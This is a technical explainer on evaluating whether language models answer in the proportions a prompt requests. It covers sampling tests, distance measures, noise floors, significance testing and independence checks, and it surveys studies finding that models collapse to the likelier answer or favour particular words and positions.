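The answer key has to include every right answer, so the question needs clear limits. The winners of a named prize between two dates form a definite set, but nobody can list all the great scientists of 2025. If the set changes over time, as with endangered species, the question also needs a date.

Answers missing from the answer key cause more trouble as the number of right answers grows. Suppose a question has four right answers, a model gives each on a quarter of its calls, and the key omits one. Measured accuracy is then 75% instead of 100%, so if the model is fully confident in its answers, it looks overconfident by 25 percentage points. Before computing any score, it helps to check whether frequent replies marked wrong are actually right.

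Grouping replies by meaning needs the same care. A common rule puts two replies in the same group only if each implies the other. "Ibuprofen" implies "a painkiller", but "a painkiller" doesn't imply "ibuprofen", so the rule puts them in different groups. The program or model that applies the rule should also receive the question, because the right grouping depends on it. Replies that describe two ways to measure the Hubble constant are different answers if the question asks for a method, but the same answer if it asks whether anyone can measure it. Splitting paraphrases makes the measured agreement too low, and merging different answers makes it too high.

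Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark answers and to group them. They compared its judgments with human ones on 300 cases and found a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That figure combines 100 judgments of correctness with 200 of similarity, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o was less reliable at one task than the other. Separate figures would be more useful, since a marking error changes accuracy and a grouping error changes confidence.

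Evaluations should report results separately for questions with different numbers of correct answers, because overconfidence on one group can cancel out underconfidence on another, as the errors for the two coins did. A useful table gives the accuracy, average confidence, calibration error and AUROC for each group, along with the AUROC for all the questions pooled.

The pooled AUROC matters because users rarely know how many right answers a question has, so they can't apply a separate correction to each type of question. The mix of types in the test should resemble the mix the model will get in use. Recording how often the model gave each right answer is also useful, because none of these confidence scores preserves those counts.

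## Measuring the proportions in which a model answers

The test for faithful sampling compares the counts from many calls with the target distribution. Suppose a prompt asks for heads 70% of the time and tails 30%, and 100 calls return 85 heads and 15 tails. These counts suggest that the model returns heads too often, but a mismatch alone doesn't show bias, because even a perfect sampler, one that draws from exactly the target distribution, rarely returns exactly 70 heads and 30 tails.

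### The test, step by step

1. Fix the target and the outcomes. The coin has two acceptable answers, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and a further category for replies that give neither.
2. Write the prompt. It should match what users will send, including any system instructions, and ask for one answer in a form that is easy to read. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, told models to "Output ONLY the number".
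3. Make $K$ independent calls. Each one starts a new conversation, with a fresh random seed and no memory. Turn off any cache that could return a stored reply.
4. Turn each reply into an answer. "Heads", "heads." and "The coin landed on heads" all count as heads. Write these rules before looking at the counts, and check some of the replies by hand.
5. Count the invalid replies separately.
6. Compare the counts with the target, and with what a perfect sampler would produce in the same number of calls.
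7. Repeat the test with the options in a different order, with the probabilities swapped, and with the prompt reworded.

The result can depend on how invalid replies are counted. Suppose the target is 70% heads and 30% tails, and 125 calls return 70 heads, 30 tails and 25 refusals. The valid answers match the target exactly, so their total variation distance is 0. If a refusal counts as an outcome with a target of 0, the shares are 56%, 24% and 20%, and the distance is 0.2. Excluding refusals measures how the model chooses when it gives a valid answer, while including them measures what users receive. Baldelli and colleagues report the share of valid replies next to the distance, so readers can judge both. When a model returns no valid answer to a prompt, the distance is undefined, and leaving that prompt out of an average makes the model look better than it is.

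In *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation with Large Language Models*, Herbold and Lemmerich (2026) trace variation in results to the wording of the prompt, the generation of the text, and the interpretation of the reply. They ask researchers to state which of these they hold fixed and which they vary. It is easy to forget that interpretation can vary. If a second language model interprets the replies, it may interpret the same reply differently from one run to the next. Running it twice on the same set shows how often this happens.

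### When token probabilities can replace the calls

Some software reports the model's token probabilities. One call then gives the proportions without sampling error if the whole answer is one token, the model gives it straight after the prompt, and the software draws from the probabilities unchanged. For example, if the probability of "heads" is 0.85, the model will answer heads on 85% of calls in the long run. Often, though, the probability of one token is not the probability of the answer.

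The probability of a single string can understate how often a model gives an answer, because the same answer can be written in several ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different strings for the same thing, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability. A model might give "heads" a probability of 0.50, "Heads" 0.30, "It's heads" 0.05 and "tails" 0.15. It answers heads 85% of the time, but a researcher who looks up only "heads" will record 50%.

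Adding up the probabilities of different replies that mean the same thing, such as "Paris", requires following a tree in which each branch is a possible next token. The tree is far too large to follow completely. Herbold and Lemmerich mention an OpenAI vocabulary of 199,997 tokens, and many services list only the few most likely. The top 20 tokens might account for nearly all the probability or, if every token were equally likely, 0.01% of it. It is safer to keep adding branches until they cover a chosen share of the probability than to follow a fixed number of tokens. If the complete replies found so far cover 99%, the total for heads is too low by at most 0.01.

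Answers can also share a first token. Suppose a prompt asks for a whole number from 1 to 20, all equally likely, and the model writes numbers digit by digit. Eleven of the 20 answers start with "1", so a perfect sampler gives that token a probability of 0.55. Someone who took this for the probability of the answer 1 would report a severe bias that doesn't exist. Baldelli and colleagues convert a target for whole answers into a target for each token. After the text $s$, the next token $v$ should have the probability

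$$q(v \mid s) = \frac{\text{total target probability of answers that start with } s \text{ followed by } v}{\text{total target probability of answers that start with } s}$$

Once the model has written "1", each of the ten digits and the end of the answer should therefore get a probability of 1/11.

Refusals cause a similar error. A researcher who compares only the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token may find a 70/30 split even though most replies start with "I can't". *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often disagreed with the written answers of instruction-tuned models of the time, and it singles out sensitive topics, where refusals are likely. First-token probabilities also depended more on the format of the prompt than the written answers did.

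The most serious obstacle in current models is reasoning text. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, note that by the time a model finishes reasoning, it may have committed itself to an answer. Suppose the reasoning ends with "so I'll say heads" on 85% of calls and "so I'll say tails" on the rest. After any one of these texts, the probability of "heads" is close to 1 or close to 0, and neither figure is the model's answer frequency. That frequency is an average over all the reasoning texts $r$ the model could have written:

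$$\Pr(a \mid x) = \sum_r \Pr(r \mid x)\,\Pr(a \mid x, r)$$

Reading the probability after each of many reasoning texts and averaging gives the right result, but it may save very few calls. The variance of a single heads-or-tails answer has two parts:

$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}_r(p_r) + \mathbb{E}_r\bigl[p_r(1-p_r)\bigr]$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability of heads after reasoning text $r$, and $p$ is its average. Reading $p_r$ instead of counting final answers removes only the last term. If $p_r$ is 0 or 1 for every text, that term is already 0 and the researcher needs as many calls as before. If $p_r$ is 0.85 for every text, one call is enough.

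Turning the reasoning off and reading the first token avoids the problem but measures a different behaviour. Gu and colleagues did this as a separate analysis and based their main results on sampled answers, which are closer to what users see. Counting sampled answers is the safer default when a model reasons, uses tools or replies in full sentences.

### Choosing a distance

Total variation distance suits named options, such as heads and tails or a list of cities. For the coin it is $\frac{1}{2}(|0.85-0.7| + |0.15-0.3|) = 0.15$, which means that 15 of the 100 replies would have to change to match the target.

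Kullback-Leibler divergence, the excess log loss mentioned earlier, compares the logarithms of the probabilities. It depends on which distribution comes first. With $\hat{q}$ for the observed shares and $p$ for the target, the two versions are

$$D(\hat{q}\,\|\,p) = \sum_i \hat{q}_i \ln\frac{\hat{q}_i}{p_i} \qquad\qquad D(p\,\|\,\hat{q}) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{\hat{q}_i}$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m = (p+\hat{q})/2$:

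$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(\hat{q}\,\|\,m)$$

These are the values for three possible results of 100 calls. The last row is a typical miss for a perfect sampler.

| Heads / tails | Total variation | $D(\hat{q}\,\Vert\,p)$ | $D(p\,\Vert\,\hat{q})$ | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 / 15 | 0.15 | 0.061 | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.30 | 0.357 | infinite | 0.117 |
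| 74 / 26 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The infinite value appears because tails has a count of zero. With many options and few calls, even a perfect sampler will miss some options, and $D(p\,\|\,\hat{q})$ will be infinite for it too. Adding a small amount to every count makes the figure finite, but the result depends on the amount added. For the 100/0 result, adding 0.5 to each count gives 0.99, and adding 0.01 gives 2.15. The other version is infinite if the model gives even one answer whose target is 0.

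Jensen-Shannon divergence is always finite and is the same whichever distribution comes first, but a value of 0.016, computed with natural logarithms, means little on its own. The same result is 0.024 with base-2 logarithms, and some papers report the square root instead, which is 0.13 with natural logarithms. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, a review of ten measures, notes that some of them are not metrics in the strict mathematical sense.

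None of these measures takes account of how far apart two numbers are. If the right answer is always 50, a model that always says 51 and one that always says 100 both have a total variation distance of 1. Wasserstein distance separates them, at 1 and 50. For numbers, it is the area between two cumulative curves, which show the share of answers at or below each value $x$:

$$W = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl|F_{\text{observed}}(x) - F_{\text{target}}(x)\bigr|\,dx$$

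Wasserstein distance applies to cities or colours only if someone defines a distance between them. It can also miss a fine pattern. If a model asked for a random number from 1 to 100 gives only even numbers, all equally often, its total variation distance from uniform is 0.5. Its Wasserstein distance is also 0.5, but that is small for numbers from 1 to 100, because only half the answers need to move, each by one step.

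The greater danger is a single extreme answer. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives the example of a value that equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ and is otherwise 0. With $n = 1{,}000$, its total variation distance from "always 0" is only 0.001, but its Wasserstein distance is 1, however large $n$ becomes. An extreme answer also occurred in practice when Baldelli and colleagues asked one model for numbers from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. Nearly all the answers should have been 0, 1, 2 or 3, but the model once replied with a number around $10^{31}$. This answer was valid, since the distribution has no upper limit, and it raised the score for the prompt to $1.4 \times 10^{28}$, even after division by the width of the target's middle 90%.

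Baldelli and colleagues left such values in and reported the median across types of distribution, so that one prompt could not dominate the summary. For some models, the summary still reflected a few extreme answers. Also reporting total variation over a few ranges of numbers, such as 0, 1, 2 and "3 or more", shows whether the rest of the answers were reasonable.

### How far a perfect sampler would miss

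The distance that a perfect sampler shows by chance is the noise floor. With $K$ calls it is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[d_{TV}] \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\frac{2\,p_i(1-p_i)}{\pi K}}$$

For the 70/30 coin, the formula gives a floor of 0.037 at 100 calls and 0.012 at 1,000, so the observed 0.15 is about four times the floor at 100 calls. The formula comes from the normal approximation to the average distance between a count and its expected value. The exact average is a classical result, which *Discrete total variation under the multinomial, Part 1* (2026) credits to de Moivre. For a fair coin flipped 100 times, the number of heads differs from 50 by 3.98 on average.

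The floor rises with the number of options:

| Target | 100 calls | 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 70/30 coin | 0.037 | 0.012 |
| 4 equal options | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 10 equal options | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 50 equal options | 0.27 | 0.09 |

A model with a measured distance of 0.12 may therefore have no bias if there are ten options, but a clear bias if there are only two. *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under $\ell_1$ Loss* (2014) proves an upper limit on the average error, which for total variation is $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{(m-1)/K}$ whatever the proportions are. So $K = (m-1)/(4\varepsilon^2)$ calls are always enough to lower the floor to $\varepsilon$. For example, ten options and a floor of 0.02 require at most 5,625 calls.

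The distance is useless when there are too few calls. A perfect sampler that picks among 1,000 equally likely cities can name at most 100 in 100 calls, so the observed distance from the target is at least 0.9. *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance* (2017) shows more generally that the observed distance stays above 0 on average even when the two distributions are identical. For an open-ended request, grouping the cities, for example by country or size, and comparing the groups' shares works better.

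Subtracting the floor from a result is wrong, even though Zhao and colleagues describe the error in separate calls as a lasting mismatch plus noise that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. When the mismatch is large, chance moves the result towards the target as often as away from it, so the floor matters most when the mismatch is small. For example, if the model's true share of heads is 85%, the average distance at 100 calls is still almost exactly 0.15.

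The easiest way to find the floor for any target and any distance is to draw $K$ answers from the target with a random number generator, compute the distance, and repeat this at least 1,000 times. The average distance is the floor, and a perfect sampler exceeds the 95th percentile only one time in 20. For the coin at 100 calls, the 95th percentile is about 0.09. Misaki and Akiba include such a baseline, using ten sets of 100 draws. Its average Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.002 on a 70/30 choice and 0.014 on a choice with nine options, so a score that is ideal for nine options could be alarming for two.

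They also ran each test ten times per model, with 100 calls each time. Repeating a test shows how much the score varies, but averaging the ten distances does not lower the floor. A perfect sampler would still average 0.037 on the coin. Pooling the ten sets of counts and then computing a single distance lowers the floor to 0.012.

### What a significance test adds

A goodness-of-fit test asks how often a perfect sampler would miss by at least as much as the model did. For named options the usual choice is the chi-square test, which compares the observed counts $O_i$ with the expected counts $E_i$:

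$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i} = \frac{(85-70)^2}{70} + \frac{(15-30)^2}{30} \approx 10.7$$

With two options, this corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. An exact calculation gives 0.0015, so a perfect sampler would land at least this far from 70/30 about three times in 2,000 tests. The approximation is usually adequate when every expected count is at least 5, so fifty equally likely options would need at least 250 calls.

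For continuous numbers, both Zhao and colleagues and Gu and colleagues use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the largest vertical gap between the cumulative curves of the model's answers and the target. Zhao and colleagues compare 1,000 answers from the model with 1,000 computer-generated draws from the target. The draws add noise, so at the significance threshold Zhao and colleagues use, the smallest gap the test detects is about 0.073. A comparison with the target's exact curve would detect a gap as small as about 0.051.

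A small p-value says that the mismatch is probably real, but it doesn't say that the mismatch is large. If the shares stay the same, chi-square grows in proportion to the number of calls. These are the results for a model that answers heads 71% of the time when the target is 70%:

| Calls | Total variation | Chi-square | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
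| 10,000 | 0.01 | 4.8 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 47.6 | below 0.00000000001 |

With enough calls, a model fails the test for an error of one percentage point, which would hurt hardly any application. With few calls, a model can pass despite a much larger error. For example, 17 heads and 3 tails in 20 calls are the same 85/15 split as before, but the p-value is 0.14. The blog post *The simplest demo that big data breaks p-value stats* shows the same dependence on sample size with a table of 162 observations, whose p-value drops from 0.99 to almost 0 when every count is multiplied by 1,000. It traces the problem to Berkson's *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test* (1938).

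With more calls, a test detects smaller errors. Zhao and colleagues made 1,000 calls per distribution and tried to allow for this with a threshold of 0.01, but that offsets only part of the effect. With 100 calls and the common threshold of 0.05, a model fails the coin-flip test when its share of heads is off by about 0.09. With 1,000 calls and a threshold of 0.01, it fails at about 0.037. Even a perfect sampler tested on 15 distributions at a threshold of 0.01 would fail at least one about 14% of the time.

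It is more useful to decide in advance how large an error the application can tolerate, then estimate the error with a confidence interval. From 85 heads in 100 calls, a 95% confidence interval for the model's true share of heads runs from about 77% to 91%, so the true distance is probably between 0.07 and 0.21. If the tolerance is 0.05, the model fails. But 100 calls are too few to show that a good model meets this tolerance, because the interval extends about 0.09 in each direction. Around 2,000 calls reduce that to 0.02.

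### Checking that the answers are independent

All these calculations assume that the answers are independent, which correct totals don't prove. Suppose a model is asked to simulate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. It writes ten flips per reply, and each of 100 replies contains exactly seven heads. The total is 700 heads in 1,000 flips, so the distance from the target is 0, which is smaller than a perfect sampler usually gets. But the number of heads in ten independent flips should have a variance of $10 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 2.1$, and here it is 0.

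A simple check for independence is to divide the observed variance of the counts by the expected variance. If the answers are independent, this ratio falls between about 0.74 and 1.30 in 95% of tests with 100 groups of answers. *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found counts that varied too little. Yang and Zhang asked five models for ten answers at a time, each with a 15% chance of being "1", and repeated the request 1,000 times per model. If the draws were independent, about 20% of replies would contain no "1", 35% would contain one, and 18% would contain three or more. Most of the models gave replies with exactly one "1" far too often.

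The ratio can also be too high. If 70 replies contain ten heads each and 30 contain ten tails each, the total is again 700 heads, but the variance is about 21, ten times what it should be. The 1,000 flips then carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, so the noise floor for 1,000 calls no longer applies. The same can happen with separate calls if conditions change during the test. Computing the ratio for answers grouped by hour, or by server if known, will reveal this.

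The order of the answers may reveal a pattern that the counts miss. Autocorrelation measures whether an answer depends on the one given $k$ places earlier. With heads as 1, tails as 0 and $\bar{x}$ for the average, it is

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K-k}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_{i+k}-\bar{x})}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

For independent answers, about 95% of these values lie within $\pm 2/\sqrt{K}$, which is 0.2 for 100 answers. Gu and colleagues asked a model for 1,024 random digits in one reply and found values that repeated every ten places. A list that keeps repeating the ten digits in the same order contains each digit equally often, but anyone who has seen the first ten can predict the rest.

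Autocorrelation is calculated from numbers, and numbering the cities on a list would be arbitrary. Counting pairs of successive answers works for any kind of option. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the flips are independent, 49% of pairs should be heads-heads, 9% tails-tails, 21% heads-tails and 21% tails-heads.

When replies contain several answers, the distribution at each position is also worth checking. Yang and Zhang asked for two answers per reply and set the chance of "1" just below 50%. Models nearly always answered "0" first and "1" second. The overall share of "1" was therefore close to half, but a program that used only the first answer would have received "0" almost every time.

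Related answers need to be checked together. Zhao and colleagues asked three models for pairs of numbers, $X$ and $Y$, that should tend to rise and fall together. When the models wrote all the pairs in one reply, each model's $Y$ values passed the test overall but failed it among the pairs where $X$ was positive. Similarly, a simulated population could have the right share of women and the right share of pensioners but too few women who are pensioners.

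Separate calls to a model are not always independent. Gu and colleagues let models write and run code that draws a random number. The code usually set no seed, and the environment that ran it seems to have started from the same seed each time, so separate calls kept returning the same results. A thousand such calls give hardly more information than one, even if the calculated noise floor is small.

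If the calls are independent and the model stays the same, the average Wasserstein distance can only fall or level off as the number of calls, $K$, grows. This follows from the formula Zhao and colleagues give, but in their tests of between 50 and 2,000 calls on two models, the distance drifted upwards, even in separate calls. They conclude that more samples expose a larger mismatch. Under their formula, however, the rise must come from chance or from some change between calls, and repeating the whole series would help to tell which.

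### Errors that cancel across prompts

Yang and Zhang also asked models to choose between two words with equal probability. For "cat" and "dog", Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly favoured whichever word came first in the prompt. If a model picks "cat" 90% of the time when it comes first and 10% when it comes second, the average over both orders is 50%, but the distance from an even split is 0.4 for each prompt. Gu and colleagues found a similar order effect with five options, where a model preferred "up" in one list, and "left" and "right" after they rearranged it.

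Swapping the probabilities can expose errors that cancel in the average, as they did for the two coins. If one prompt asks for 70% heads and another for 70% tails, a model that always gives the more likely side correctly averages 50% heads across the two prompts but is 0.3 from the target on each. The swap also helps to explain a failure, because a model that always answers "heads" out of a preference for the word would be 0.3 from the target on the first prompt and 0.7 on the second.

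The solution is to compute the distance for each prompt before averaging, and to report the worst prompt as well as the mean. Baldelli and colleagues used a strict version of this when they tested four rewordings, comparing the worst result of each model they had trained with the best result of the original model.

Sometimes the average over prompts is the right thing to measure. If a product reshuffles the options for each user, the users as a group receive the average over all orders, and a preference for the first position does them no harm. The test should then reshuffle the options on every call, as the product does for each user.

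### What a report should state

With the following details, a reader can check a claim about proportions or repeat the test:

- the target distribution, where it came from, and the full list of outcomes
- the exact prompts, with every order and rewording
- the model version, the dates of the calls, the temperature and other sampling settings, and whether the model could reason or use tools
- the number of calls per prompt, whether each call returned one answer or several, and how the software set its random seeds
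- the rules for reading replies and merging equivalent answers, and the share of invalid replies for each prompt
- the raw counts, from which anyone can compute a different distance
- the distance for each prompt, with the base of the logarithm or any rescaling
- the average and the 95th percentile for a random number generator with the same target and number of calls
- the tolerance, chosen before the test, and a confidence interval to compare with it
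- the results of the independence checks
- for token probabilities, the point in the text at which the researcher read them and the share of the total probability they cover

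## How models depart from proportions they are told to follow

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies have all failed tests of whether they follow proportions stated in the prompt. Some nearly always give the more likely answer, while others favour a particular word or position.

### Always giving the likelier answer

Yang and Zhang gave models a simple request, to answer "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for "1" on 45% of calls, it gave that answer on 2 calls out of 100. They then varied the requested share from 0 to 100%, making 100 calls at each setting. Gemini's share of "1" stayed close to 0 until the request reached 50%, then jumped to nearly 100%, whereas a faithful model's share would rise steadily with the request. Seven other models showed the same jump.

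These models respond only to which number in the prompt is larger, and they give the corresponding answer every time. Their total variation distance from the target therefore equals the target probability of the less likely answer, which is 0.45 for a 55/45 request but 0.01 for a 99/1 request. A test that used only lopsided targets would make a model that never varies its answer look almost perfect.

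Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the highest value available, hardly changed the result. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured how far temperature would have to rise for gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their prompt asked for answer A on 70% of calls and B on 30%, and all 200 replies were A. When they swapped the percentages, the model switched to B. Depending on the target, the logit of the most likely token was between 3.75 and 16 higher than that of the next. At a temperature of 2, a gap of 14 shrinks to 7, which still means odds of about 1,100 to 1. To turn that gap into 70/30 odds, the temperature would have to be

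$$T = \frac{14}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} \approx 17$$

Smaller changes in temperature help some models a little. When Zhao and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature from 0.2 to 1.2, the distance between the proportions of its answers and those of a 70/30 coin fell from 0.32 to 0.21. The distance for Gemma 3, an open model from Google, stayed at 0.32.

The problem persists in newer models. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (November 2026), Foster asked six models to choose between two letters with a stated probability. The nine probabilities ranged from 1% to 99%, and the prompts varied the letters and their order. The table shows results for the eight probabilities other than 50%, when each model reasoned before answering.

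| Model | Replies | Less likely letter | Expected from a perfect sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 960 | 0 | 166 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 960 | 0 | 166 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 960 | 6 | 166 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3,840 | 0 | 666 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 3,840 | 0 | 666 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 3,840 | 46 | 666 |

Haiku and Flash are the smaller models in their makers' ranges, so the largest current models could behave differently.

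Qwen3.8's average error over the nine settings rose from 9.1 percentage points when it answered immediately to 18.4 when it reasoned first. A model that always chose the likelier letter and split the 50/50 request evenly would have an average error of 15.4 points. The remaining 3 points of Qwen3.8's error with reasoning came from the 50/50 request, where it was about 27 points off.

Some small models instead favour the less likely option. When Nemotron answered without reasoning, it chose one letter more than half the time although the prompt gave that letter a probability of 1%, apparently because the prompt named it first when giving the odds. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, and the model gave "heads" a token probability of 0.678. The distance between the stated probability and the model's is about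 0.67. With two options, always choosing the likelier one gives a distance of at most 0.5, so a larger distance means that the model favours the less likely option.

### Correct odds, wrong answers

Models also fail when they have to work out the proportions themselves. Yang and Zhang gave five models a problem from genetics, in which software assigns short RNA fragments to the genes they came from. One fragment fits genes A and B equally well. So far, 1,000 other fragments have matched only A and 1,500 have matched only B. Yang and Zhang asked each model to assign the fragment so that the final totals would reflect the genes' true activity.

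The right policy is to choose A on 40% of calls. All five models derived this policy in their reasoning but almost never chose A. If a laboratory had 1,000 such fragments and a model assigned them all to B, gene A's share of the total would fall from 40% to about 29%.

Yang and Zhang also tested a game in which the model wins if it makes the same choice as its opponent. The model wins or loses $1.50 when it picks heads and $1 when it picks tails. If the model picks heads with probability $p$, the opponent can expect to win $1 - 2.5p$ dollars by picking heads and $2.5p - 1$ dollars by picking tails. These are equal at $p = 0.4$, so in equilibrium the model picks heads 40% of the time.

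As the prizes changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched abruptly from one answer to the other, as they had with the coin. The answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 neither switched abruptly nor matched the correct proportions. When the researchers recast a similar game as a start-up choosing between a luxury and an affordable product, the answers became erratic and the models were less likely to consider the equilibrium.

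Foster read a sample of the models' reasoning in a similar game. In all 48 sampled replies from Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Claude Haiku 5.5 (Haiku in only one of the two roles), the model calculated the equilibrium and then argued for a single option. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

The game results are weaker evidence of failure than the coin flip results. Foster's prompt described a single round and didn't ask for randomness. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, every option has the same expected payoff, so always picking heads does no worse than randomizing. Always picking heads becomes a mistake once opponents can learn the habit, for example by playing against many copies of the same model.

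### Preferences for a position or a word

Lovering and colleagues tested 12 models, all from 2024 or earlier, so their figures may not apply to current ones. They wrote three sets of unfinished sentences:

- **Marbles** (165,000 problems). Someone picks at random from known numbers of marbles or other objects in two colours.
- **Word problems** (33,600). The same numbers appear in a story, such as lightning striking a tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars.
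- **Intervals** (4,500). Someone picks a whole number from a range, with every number equally likely.

The researchers read the token probabilities directly, adding together variants such as "red" and "Red". They first measured how much of the total probability was on valid options, then used relative entropy to check whether the probabilities were too concentrated or too spread out. They also report a Wasserstein distance, but for two options it is the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. If a model puts all its probability on those options, this distance is about 1.41 times the total variation distance.

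With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, gpt-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7% instead of the correct 50.2%. The table compares the average distances of some of the post-trained models with those of simple rules. Lower is better.

| | Marbles | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on the larger group | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 100% on the larger group | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Always the first option | 0.71 | 0.71 |
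| gpt-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| gpt-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

A rule that gives the larger group 70%, whatever the numbers, did better than all 12 models on both sets. On the word problems, even a rule that always chooses the larger group did better than all of them.

The errors depended on order and wording as well as on the numbers. Gpt-4o-mini often chose the first colour in the sentence, while Llama-3.1-8B often chose the second. The colours themselves also mattered. Gpt-4o-mini tended to choose the larger group if "white" came first, but if "white" came second it tended to choose the other colour. In one example with 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of another, the correct probability for the rarer colour was 0.34, but Llama-3.1-8B gave it 0.69 when it was purple and 0.03 when it was white.

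Lovering and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. On the marble problems, the base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours because the sentence could continue in many other ways. Their distances are therefore hard to compare with those of the post-trained models. The interval problems allow a fairer comparison, since the base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid numbers.

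There, the distances were 0.13 to 0.21 for the base models and 0.22 to 0.71 for the post-trained ones. The base models' most likely number had an average probability of 28%, close to the ideal 23%, but after post-training it was 66%. However, the researchers told the post-trained models to match the numbers in the text, while the base models just continued the sentence, so training may not explain the whole difference.

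A model's preference for one word can affect its choices most when the odds are even. In Yang and Zhang's test with 11 pairs of equally likely words, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" over "moon" 98% of the time. When the researchers lowered the requested share of the first word to 49%, the model stopped choosing that word in all 11 pairs, so a difference of two percentage points in the odds outweighed even its strongest preferences. By contrast, gpt-4o-mini often chose the first colour even when the other was much more common.

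A model told to choose uniformly among many options can still give one answer most of the time. Jang and colleagues asked gpt-4o for a uniformly random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 on 78% of calls. When they forbade 42, it answered 37 on 52% of calls. When they asked for a number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 on 97% of calls.

These preferences can spoil ordinary tasks like writing quizzes. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical questions each, with the correct answers spread evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and only 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B. In a similar test, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, found that Qwen3.5-9B put 63.9% of correct answers at C.

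### Totals that are too regular

Models come closer to the requested proportions when they can see their earlier answers, but the answers are then no longer independent. Yang and Zhang scored how closely Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers followed a step function, where 1 means a perfect step and 0 means the right proportions. The score for all its answers together fell from 0.50 with two answers per reply to 0.25 with three and 0.14 with ten. But its ninth and tenth answers, each taken separately, were still far from the requested proportions. Qwen 3 didn't improve in the same way. In the test with a 15% chance of "1", it gave no "1" in 98.8% of its ten-answer replies, compared with about 20% for a perfect sampler.

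Foster had models make ten choices in a row and showed them their previous choices before each new one. When told to split their choices 50/50 between two letters, five of the six models reached shares between 49% and 55%, but mostly by alternating. They switched letters on 80% to 99% of consecutive choices, whereas independent choices would switch half the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while independent choices would produce only about 12 such sequences. When the prompt asked for one letter a third of the time, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of the 48 sequences, compared with about 12 for independent choices.

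People also have difficulty choosing at random. Lovering and colleagues asked ten volunteers to choose heads or tails at random 100 times per game, while a program guessed each choice from the previous ones. The program guessed right 67% of the time against people and 60% to 67% of the time against three GPT models. Only 7% of the human sequences passed a test of independence, compared with 19% to 43% of the models' sequences and 98% of those from a random number generator.

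### More complicated targets

Adding just a third option makes the errors harder to predict. Yang and Zhang fixed the chance of "1" at 40% and varied the chance of "2", leaving the rest for "0". When "1" was the most likely answer, five models gave it almost every time, as expected. But when "0" had a 50% chance and "2" had 10%, the share of "0" answers ranged from 0% to 100% across models.

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 models on 15 distributions, collecting 1,000 numbers for each, either in a single reply or in separate calls. A model passed a test if its numbers didn't differ significantly from the target distribution. In a single reply, the best model, GPT-4o, passed 40% of the tests and the median model passed 7%. In separate calls, Llama 4 Scout passed one test, a coin weighted 70/30, and the other ten models passed none.

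The researchers sorted the distributions into three groups by complexity. The simplest were the coin, the uniform distribution and the normal distribution. The middle group had limits on which values are possible, such as whole numbers or positive numbers. The most complex had extreme values or several parameters. Adding up their results for all 11 models gives these totals:

| Group | Distributions | Passes in a single reply | Passes in separate calls |
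|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 3 | 11 of 33 | 1 of 33 |
| Middle | 4 | 1 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Most complex | 8 | 6 of 88 | 0 of 88 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that performance falls steadily as distributions become more complex. In a single reply, the models clearly did best on the simplest group, but they did slightly better on the most complex group than on the middle one. GPT-4o passed all three tests in the simplest group, none of the four in the middle group and three of the eight in the most complex group.

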